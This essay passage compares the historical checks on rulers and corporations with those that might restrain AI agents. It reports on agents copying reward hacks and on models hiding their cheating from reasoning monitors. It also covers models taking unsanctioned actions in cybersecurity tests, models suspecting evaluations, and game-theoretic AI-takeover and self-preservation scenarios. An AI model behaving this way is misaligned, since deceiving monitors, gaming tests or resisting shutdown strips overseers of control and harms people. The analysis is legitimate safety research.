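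The psychologist Tom Tyler has the best-known evidence that people obey the law for reasons other than fear. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he asked 1,575 people in Chicago how often they broke six laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking the law less. Legitimacy mattered more than their estimate of the risk of being caught, but less than their own sense of right and wrong. People were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate if they thought the authorities followed fair procedures.

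Tyler relied on people's own reports of mostly minor offences, and the link may not be causal, since someone who dislikes rules might both speed and distrust the police. None of his subjects had a ruler's power, either. The findings may matter most for the soldiers and clerks a ruler depends on. If their obedience depends on whether they consider him legitimate, a ruler who openly breaks the law may lose their help, even if they don't fear later punishment.

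The Marxist historian E. P. Thompson dealt more directly with what restrains rulers themselves. His *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is a history of the Black Act of 1723, which made dozens of offences, including some kinds of poaching, punishable by death. Thompson thought that England's landowners used such laws to protect their property and power, but that the law could justify their rule only if it looked fair, which required them to lose some cases. In 1765, for example, a court ruled against government agents who had searched the house of the writer John Entick under a minister's warrant, because no law authorised such a search. Thompson called the rule of law "an unqualified human good", which dismayed some fellow Marxists.

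Thompson's mechanism works on rulers who need to be believed. England's landowners had no large police force and relied on juries and the general acquiescence of the poor, so they needed people to accept their rhetoric and were constrained by it. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation could abandon the rhetoric.

The early United States relied on duty without much force. Under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how states gave too little even while fighting for independence. Every state had agreed to the arrangement, but each had an incentive to let the others pay. James Madison blamed a "mistaken confidence" in the good faith and honour of the state legislatures. The constitution of 1787 let the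 national government tax citizens directly. The states had levied some taxes under the old system, so duty had some effect, but not enough to support a government.

### Worcester v. Georgia

In the 1830s the state of Georgia wanted the Cherokee nation's land. It convicted Samuel Worcester, a missionary, of living there without a state licence and sentenced him to four years' hard labour. In March 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and that the conviction was void. Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison.

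President Andrew Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision was "still born", because the court could not coerce Georgia. The court had not ordered Jackson himself to do anything, and he probably never made the remark attributed to him, that Chief Justice John Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it.

In November 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders, and Jackson prepared to enforce them. He did not want Georgia to side with South Carolina, so his allies pressed for a settlement. Worcester dropped his case and Georgia's governor released him in January 1833. The Cherokee gained nothing from the settlement. Federal soldiers forced them west in 1838, and several thousand died.

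Worcester v. Georgia fits Weingast's game well. Georgia robbed one group, the Cherokee, and gave their land to another, its white citizens, who had the votes. Georgia released Worcester once a stronger party needed the dispute to end. The case counts against the view that legitimacy binds by itself, although one could reply that many Georgians had never accepted the court's authority over the matter. Hart's theory would then explain why the ruling failed, but the Cherokee would be no better protected.

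### Truman's steel mills and Nixon's tapes

Two later presidents obeyed rulings that hurt them badly. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them, and he gave them back the same day, although he thought the decision was wrong. The workers then went on strike for about seven weeks. Truman seems to have believed that a president must obey the court. He also had little chance of running the mills without their managers, and Congress had given him no support.

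Richard Nixon's compliance is harder to attribute to principle. On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered him, by eight votes to none, to hand over recordings that prosecutors wanted for the Watergate trials. One of them showed that he had approved a plan to obstruct the FBI's investigation. His lawyer had avoided promising that Nixon would obey, but that evening the White House announced that he would. He released that recording's transcript on 5 August, lost nearly all his remaining support in Congress, and left office four days later.

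Congress was the power that balanced Nixon's. A House committee began its televised debate on impeachment on the evening of the ruling, and open defiance would have given the committee another charge against him. Nixon might have hoped to survive a Senate trial if the tape stayed secret, but hardly after defying a unanimous court that included three of his own appointees.

Legitimacy still mattered, because it explains why Congress would have punished Nixon. Many Republicans had defended him until then, and they probably would not have agreed on any other limit, but they could agree that a president has to obey the Supreme Court. If some of them believed this as a matter of principle, as Hart would expect, their belief made Congress a stronger check on Nixon. The case supports both theories, and it does not show what Nixon would have done if Congress had been loyal to him.

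### The US executive and the courts in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second term has come closer to testing that. Farrier (2026), in *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*, counts 225 executive orders and about 600 legal challenges in the first year of the term. About 30 per cent of district court decisions went against the administration or halted its actions. Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress and showed little interest in defending these rulings.

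Trump did not defy the most expensive ruling against him. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not allow him to impose tariffs. The same day, he announced new ones under a different law, which limits them to 15 per cent and to 150 days unless Congress extends them. He could therefore keep much of his policy, though with less freedom. The importers who had brought the case had a lot of money at stake and would have gone straight back to court if he had kept charging them.

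The administration was much slower to help Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to a prison in El Salvador in March 2025 despite an order forbidding it. In April the Supreme Court told it to facilitate his release. Officials replied that El Salvador now held him, but they brought him back in June, after prosecutors had charged him with smuggling migrants. A federal judge who had tried to stop other deportation flights found grounds to hold officials in contempt, but appeals delayed his inquiry for most of the year. In July *The Washington Post* reported that the administration had been accused of defying the courts in about a third of the more than 160 cases in which a judge had issued a substantive ruling.

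The contrast suggests that the administration obeyed more readily when the winning side was strong. But Abrego Garcia came back even though he had no power of his own, perhaps partly because other people saw his case as a threat to themselves. J. Harvie Wilkinson, a conservative appeals judge, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to American citizens. This reasoning leads group B to resist on behalf of group A.

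Counting the rulings a president obeys could overstate how constrained he is, because courts choose what to order. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Marshall's court said that President Thomas Jefferson's government had wrongly withheld a man's appointment but decided that it had no jurisdiction to order a remedy, so Jefferson had no order to disobey. By late December 2025 the Supreme Court had sided at least partly with the Trump administration on 23 of the administration's 32 emergency applications. The justices may have agreed with the administration, or some may have wanted to avoid a fight they could lose. Farrier favours a partisan explanation, citing research finding that justices on the current court are far less likely to check a president of their own party.

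Farrier thinks courts cannot restrain a president without Congress, which has made itself weaker than it meant to be. A 1976 law let both houses end a national emergency by simple majorities. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down that kind of procedure, so Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 Congress voted to end one of Trump's emergencies, but he vetoed the measure and the majorities were too small to override him. In the invented example, this is like the ruler's strength rising from 5 to 7 while each group's strength stays at 3.

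### Obedience with nothing to fear

Many drivers stop at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning, even though they want to drive on and no one could catch them. So the strong form of the thesis is false if it covers everyone and every law. It is more plausible if it covers only powerful actors with a great deal to gain. The presidents discussed here do not refute that narrower version, since each of them needed people who might have turned on him.

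Jigme Singye Wangchuck, king of Bhutan from 1972 to 2006, is perhaps the nearest thing to a counterexample. He faced no strong opposition, and many of his subjects wanted him to keep his powers. Yet in 1998 he handed day-to-day government to ministers chosen by the National Assembly and insisted that the assembly should be able to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. He then ordered work on a democratic constitution and abdicated in favour of his son. Bhutan held its first parliamentary election in 2008, and its kings have kept to the new arrangement.

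His stated motive was that a country should not depend on the qualities of one person. He may also have been thinking of Bhutan's neighbours, since India had absorbed the kingdom of Sikkim in 1975 and a civil war was weakening the monarchy in Nepal. Bhutan relied heavily on India for aid and defence, so he faced some outside pressure. Still, nobody seems to have been able to force him, and his own judgement looks like the main cause.

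His restraint did not protect everyone. In the early 1990s his government drove out much of the country's Nepali-speaking minority, and about 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. They had no more power over him than his other subjects did, but he treated them very differently. When a ruler's obedience to the law depends on his motives, it extends only as far as those motives do, like the mother's attention to the crying baby in Hinton's example. The king apparently gave the assembly the power to remove his successors because he did not want to rely on their motives.

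## How AI agents differ from corporations and states

The king of Bhutan did not want his country to depend on the motives of future kings, and people have at least as much reason not to depend on the motives of AI agents. The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that they won't have to, because whatever has kept corporations and states in check would also work on AI agents. Judging by the historical cases, those checks worked mostly because of five conditions. Corporations and states need human staff, who can refuse orders or reveal what they know. Courts can punish individuals within them. They usually face rivals of similar strength, they grow slowly enough for others to react, and their members are hard to coordinate.

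### Whether AI could become stronger than humanity

In their reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein argue that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each consists of relatively few people. Even Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide. A corporation could still be dangerous if its members worked together extremely well, but they only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is difficult. Jenner and Treutlein grant that economic competition might eventually have very bad results, but they expect this to happen far more slowly than AI improves, if it happens at all.

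Jenner and Treutlein see no such limit on AI. Grace had asked whether a system somewhat more capable than the best human could take control. Jenner and Treutlein think it matters more whether developers will stop before they build a system that can. They doubt developers will, because people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases, and because competition keeps making goals harder. If one political party uses a powerful AI system to place its election advertisements, the other party needs a system that can beat it. A system that achieves what all of humanity currently can't must find methods nobody has thought of, and many of those methods would involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

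A commenter on their reply objected that the capability needed for a takeover rises over time. An AI system that could take over the world of 2022 is possible, but by the time anyone builds it, people will have more experience controlling AI and will have other AI systems to help them. The commenter compared this to the history of weapons. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could have done it with far fewer. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. A soldier who wants power has to recruit others, and can't be sure they will back him.

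How much this helps depends on which side improves faster. Suppose that society's defences are ten times as strong as the most dangerous AI system, and that the system's strength doubles every year. If the defences improve by 50 per cent a year, AI overtakes them in about eight years. If they improve by 90 per cent a year, that takes about 45 years. If they also double every year, AI never overtakes them.

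One of the pair conceded that their reply had not dealt well with this objection, but expected AI to improve much faster than people get better at handling it. In that case, the defences would have to improve mostly through AI systems that check other AI systems. The commenter thought the main question was whether AI systems would collude. AI systems have more in common with one another than people do, especially if they are copies, but secret coordination is difficult for anyone.

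### Staff and punishment

An agent that can run copies of itself has little need of human accomplices, but it still runs on chips that companies own, in buildings that need a lot of electricity and regular repairs. The people who supply these things have a kind of leverage over the agent, like the South African banks that closed the Guptas' accounts. They can use this leverage only if they know what the agent is doing and can cut it off without also cutting off services that everyone depends on.

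Punishment is harder to transfer to AI agents. A penalty deters an offender only if it takes away something the offender values, so a fine would not deter an agent that owns nothing. An agent may or may not care about being shut down. It is also unclear what a court should punish. If a thousand copies of a model are running and one of them breaks into a server, deleting that copy achieves almost nothing. Deleting all of them would hurt the company's customers, much as destroying Arthur Andersen hurt its employees.

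Developers can instead change a model's dispositions directly by retraining it, which no court can do to a manager. But penalties during training can also teach a model to hide what it does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning to catch it cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention.

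### Whether AI agents would check one another

Several companies now have models of roughly similar ability, so an AI agent that tried to seize power would have rivals. That protects people only if the rivals side with them and do not all fail in the same way. Vaid ran 17 experiments relevant to this, with 20,111 agents and six frontier models, to find out whether agents learn to cheat from one another.

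Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

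When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Catching the cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, which still showed them a method that passed the test.

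Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and did not label any work as accepted. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, that share reached only 12 per cent.

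Warnings worked even better in small teams. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two warnings. When the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated. This resembles Granovetter's model, in which the first person to act can decide what everyone else does. An honest agent may stop a bad habit from spreading if it speaks up before the system approves the behaviour.

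The results weaken the hope that AI agents will be as hard to coordinate as a company's employees, since these agents engaged in the same misconduct without anyone planning it. But they provide little evidence about secret collusion, because the cheating was in plain view and the agents had no larger aim in common. Agents that share a bad habit can still be poor at carrying out a joint plan. For example, the copies of Claude discarded each other's work during the translation of Bun.

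Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. Still, a team of different models might be safer than a team of copies, because different models are less likely to all cheat in the same situation. It is unclear how far the cheating would carry over to other work. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

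### Testing, inspecting and retraining

People can do things to an AI system that no government can do to a company. They can put it through the same test a thousand times, read what it wrote at each step, retrain it and switch it off. They also choose its training, whereas a regulator has to work with the managers a company already has. An AI agent begins without property or legal standing, so it can't lawfully fund a candidate, sue a regulator or appeal against being shut down. But it may be able to use money and accounts that people have entrusted to it.

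Inspection of AI agents can be very thorough. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some relevant transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January.

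It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No prosecutor could examine so complete a record of what a company's employees had done. But one incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and a Claude model that looks for other Claude models' misconduct may share their blind spots.

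Choosing how a model is trained does not guarantee the intended result. The agent that broke into a software maintainer's email was running Claude Mythos 5 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed this incident and its own on weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in reports on earlier models.

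AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). These cases show that people can slow or halt AI work when they choose to, but they are not evidence about an agent that is trying to keep running.

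Retraining may also reduce a bad tendency without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) in 40 per cent of tests, and retraining lowers this to 3 per cent. A regulator that cut an industry's offences as sharply would have done very well, but a 3 per cent failure rate is far too high where a single failure is irreversible.

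### Models that suspect a test

Test results are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure does not show that the tests were useless, because a model can consider this possibility and still behave as it otherwise would.

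Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

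The same article criticises Anthropic for offering hardly any estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, as Volkswagen's cars did when they detected one. Or it might have behaved worse, taking risks it would have avoided if it had thought the consequences were real. Testers can look inside the model for signs of suspicion, which gives them an advantage over the regulators who examined Volkswagen's cars.

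The institutions overseeing AI agents may lose some of their advantages. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, but the monitor can't detect a plan that never appears in the text it reads. AISI found that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Whether the checks can keep up

For now, the main protection seems to be that the models are not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic rates the risk of such harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July had been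 low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their own review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and worked under older terms that let the company veto publication, although it removed nothing. Better access might have changed their view in either direction. One difficulty is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to score well on alignment benchmarks.

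Limited capability is a protection, but AI companies are working quickly to remove it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

Outsiders can't easily check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

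The United States took four years to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. A rule for AI agents that took as long would come too late, after many new versions had been released. Legislatures, courts and elections still work at roughly the speed they always have. The commenter who called takeover a moving target could reply that defenders are getting faster too, citing Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts, but people would still need those institutions to decide what to do with whatever the AI reviewers found.

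This table applies each condition to the AI agents of late 2026. The first five rows are the conditions that helped restrain corporations and states, and the others are advantages that people have over AI but not over corporations or states.

| Condition | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs human staff who can refuse | Fails | Copies can replace accomplices, though people still supply chips and power |
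| Contains individuals whom a court can punish | Fails | An agent has no property to lose and may not care about being shut down |
| Faces rivals of similar strength | Uncertain | Comparable models exist, but they may not side with people |
| Grows slowly enough for others to react | Fails | New models appear within months, new rules within years |
| Has members who are hard to coordinate | Uncertain | Cheating spreads between agents, but nobody has shown that they can carry out a secret joint plan |
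| People can test and inspect it | Holds, but weakening | Records are very complete, but models often suspect a test |
| People can retrain it and switch it off | Holds | Companies control the machines and have paused work after incidents |
| Has no property or legal standing | Holds | It can act only through what people entrust to it or what it steals |
| Lacks the capability for catastrophic harm | Probably holds | METR's best guess about the models of July 2026, which newer ones have since replaced |

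## Proposals to bring AI agents under law as corporations were

A court can fine a corporation only because the law lets corporations own money. AI agents own nothing, so some legal scholars have asked whether to give them part of the legal status that corporations have. Others would design agents to obey the law without giving them rights.

### What legal personhood did for corporations

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Human beings are legal persons automatically, while corporations are legal persons because the state grants them that status, which lets them own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Suppose 200 people put money into a shipping business that is not a legal person. A supplier with an unpaid bill might have to work out which of the 200 had agreed to the purchase, and each investor's death could make it unclear who owned the ships. If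 the business is a legal person, the supplier can sue the company, and the court can seize a ship to cover the debt.

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for creating a legal person: convenience, which explains corporations, and moral worth, which explains why the law came to recognise formerly enslaved people as full persons. He thinks neither reason yet justifies personhood for AI, although most states could grant it. India has recognised temples as legal persons, and New Zealand has recognised a river. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause.

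Legal personhood would give victims somebody to sue when they can't trace an injury to a human mistake. Chesterman objects that an AI system may have no money to pay them. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car. Companies already use subsidiaries with few assets to avoid liability in a similar way, and courts sometimes make the owners pay. But a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people, while even the makers of an AI system may not understand its behaviour.

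A legislature could require every such car to hold, say, $1 million, which would compensate the pedestrian but might not deter the car. Chesterman would rather keep makers and users responsible, with strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harm. Software does not need personhood to do business, since American law already treats a contract made by a program as made by the person using it. He also warns that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on a state that can compel obedience, and a state might be unable to compel a superintelligent system.

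### Trade as a way out of conflict

Chesterman is mainly concerned with who is held responsible for harm, while Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to prevent a war between people and AI systems. They consider systems that have moderate power, can anticipate what people will do, and have goals that conflict with people's. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight.

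Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do so, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The AI has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals if the company deletes it. The police and perhaps the army would side with the company, so the AI could end up in conflict with everyone.

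In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side either attacks, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and gets on with its own aims. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking, regardless of what humans do, and the same is true of humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

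Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects deletion. Promising not to delete it might help a little. Suppose the law stops humans from treating an obedient AI too badly, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting a war worth 1,000 to it. But this result depends heavily on the numbers. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of it to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The arrangement would then be unstable. The AI would also doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

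Both sides gain from a contract. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. Without a court, each party would be tempted to take what the other had delivered and give nothing back, but an enforceable contract removes that temptation. A contract not to fight would not work, because if the AI won, there would be no court left in which to sue it. But the two sides can repeatedly make small exchanges that a court can enforce.

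Salib and Goldstein assume that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by a surprise attack. If one side trades peacefully, the other then does best by trading peacefully too. But war remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. As in Weingast's game between a ruler and two groups, the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while doing so still requires humans to give something up and is therefore a believable sign that they intend to trade.

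The AI would also need the right to own property, so that it could keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it, so that people could not extract good terms by threatening it. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because a system that can copy itself freely or hide its abilities could upset the balance.

They also think these rights would make punishment work. An AI with savings and customers has something to lose, so a regulator could fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, as a professional body can disbar a dishonest lawyer. The law could forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to spend its money on weapons and political influence. Fines would still have the limit that Coffee described for companies, since an AI can't pay more than it owns.

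### When taking pays better than trading

The figure of 1,667 exchanges treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is too optimistic. If *d* is the value of the next exchange compared with this one, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − *d*)

With a *d* of 0.999, that comes to 3,000, so no number of exchanges would match the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is worth more than an attack only if *d* is above 0.9994. A *d* that high may be realistic if the two sides trade every few minutes and expect to continue for decades, but it is much less realistic for a model that expects its developer to replace it within months.

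A bigger difficulty is that an AI may become able to win a war with little destruction. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If we change the numbers so that the AI would win 95 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, the AI can expect about 93 per cent from fighting, and people could keep the peace only by letting it have nearly everything. If trade would increase the total from 100 units to 120, people could keep up to 27, but they would still have to hand over most of what they own.

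Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails against an AI that can easily defeat humanity. If such a system is the first candidate for rights, they write, "We are dead either way." They argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, because even a system that is better than people at everything can gain from hiring them. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI short of chips might similarly pay people to look after its servers so that it can use the chips for harder problems.

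This argument works only if the AI's scarcest resource is something people do not need. If that resource were energy, every person the AI kept alive would use some of it up. The argument also gives a strong party a reason to buy from a weak one instead of doing the work itself, but no reason to pay for things it can take. The East India Company had all the rights that Salib and Goldstein would give an AI, and it traded profitably in Bengal for generations. Once it controlled Bengal's taxes, it used them to buy the goods it shipped to Britain, so Bengalis were in effect paying for their own exports.

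Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares in an experiment became more likely to vote for parties favouring peace. Neither study involved a group that could have seized everything the other owned at little risk. Trade can also fail to prevent war between rivals of similar strength, as it did in 1914 between Britain and Germany, which were major trading partners.

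The proposed rights might also help an AI become too powerful for its checks to contain, since it could spend its earnings on more computing power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger and rely on the duties attached to those rights to limit it. Kolt, who is more worried, points out that legal recognition helped corporations become powerful enough to shape the law in their favor, and expects that AI agents with broad rights could do the same.

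### Obedience by design

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and treat the law as a set of risks. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user better.

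An AI henchman, meaning an agent willing to break the law for its user, would be a better criminal than most human accomplices because it would not testify against its user in exchange for a lighter sentence, and the user might be able to erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues expect strong demand for such agents, because every legal limit on an agent also limits what its user can get from it. They therefore think the law has to require agents that follow the law, at least where agents exercise government power.

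O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. They argue that although a knife is not to blame for a stabbing, a knife that could tell it was about to be used for murder, and could retract its blade, should have to do so. Slavery, which imposed duties on people while denying them rights, is the uncomfortable precedent, and they reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for better parallels in existing law, including one in Spain, but has doubts about whether the idea is technically feasible.

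Current AI systems can read a statute, search for recent cases and reason about both, so developers could train an agent to follow the law in general instead of translating each law into code, as earlier writers imagined programmers would have to do. Kolt reports that researchers have built tests for offences such as insider trading and deceptive marketing, and that telling an agent to comply with the law sometimes improves its behaviour.

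O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the rival candidate. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents immunity from prosecution for some official acts, and dissenting justices feared that it would cover an order like this, although other lawyers disagree. The killing would be murder whether or not anyone could prosecute the president, and agents that refused the order would prevent it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) conclude that governments must verify this kind of obedience to the law before they entrust agents with power.

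Most cases would be less clear than murder. An agent that refused every action with the slightest chance of being illegal would be useless, and O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents run some legal risk. But agents act so often that small risks add up. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and accepts a 1 per cent chance that each is illegal, it may break the law about 100 times a day.

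### Whose law

O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws an agent should follow, but they give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic rules about compensating people for harm. Cullen O'Keefe's earlier *Law-Following AI 1* (2022) asks only for compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules". More than forty scholars discussed the open questions in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to record a consensus.

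Somebody has to choose which laws an agent must follow. An agent working for a Chinese company in a Malaysian data centre, on American chips, might face three governments that disagree about whether it may run. Authorities within a single country can disagree too. In 1832, an agent employed by the state of Georgia would have had to choose between Georgia's law, which put Samuel Worcester in prison, and the Supreme Court's ruling against his imprisonment.

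Law-following agents would protect people much better from a self-coup than from state capture. Law-following AI soldiers might have refused Yoon's orders. But Fidesz had the votes to replace Hungary's constitution lawfully, and law-following officials would have helped it do so. Kolt adds that agents might enforce the law so thoroughly that civil disobedience becomes impossible. People who want to challenge an unjust law might be punished before they could make their case.

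The economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on law in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared people in a future with very capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer their new neighbours and may not share their tastes or beliefs, but they mainly need those neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they barely understood.

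Bringing AI agents under law has a practical advantage over trying to give them human values. People disagree about values, but they already live among strangers under common laws. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate target than values chosen by a company. A reader of O'Keefe's 2022 post objected that an AI that cared about human preferences would follow good laws anyway. That is probably true, but laws are at least written down, and developers can't yet be sure of producing such an AI.

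Hanson's argument is weaker where he assumes that robots would keep people inside their legal system. Georgia's legal system protected white citizens' property while taking the Cherokee's land. Robots could likewise respect one another's property and still agree to confiscate what people own. They would hesitate if each feared being next. The security of Hanson's retirees therefore depends on a balance of power among the robots, and on the robots finding it hard to treat people as a separate case.

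### Obeying the letter and writing the law

Kolt uses the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes to describe an agent that follows only the letter of the law. Holmes suggested looking at law from the point of view of a "bad man" who cares only about penalties. The security researcher Bruce Schneier has imagined giving such an agent the world's financial data, all its laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Apple's tax arrangements depended on a mismatch between two countries' rules. An agent that could compare every country's rules might find thousands of mismatches, some too complicated for any regulator to notice.

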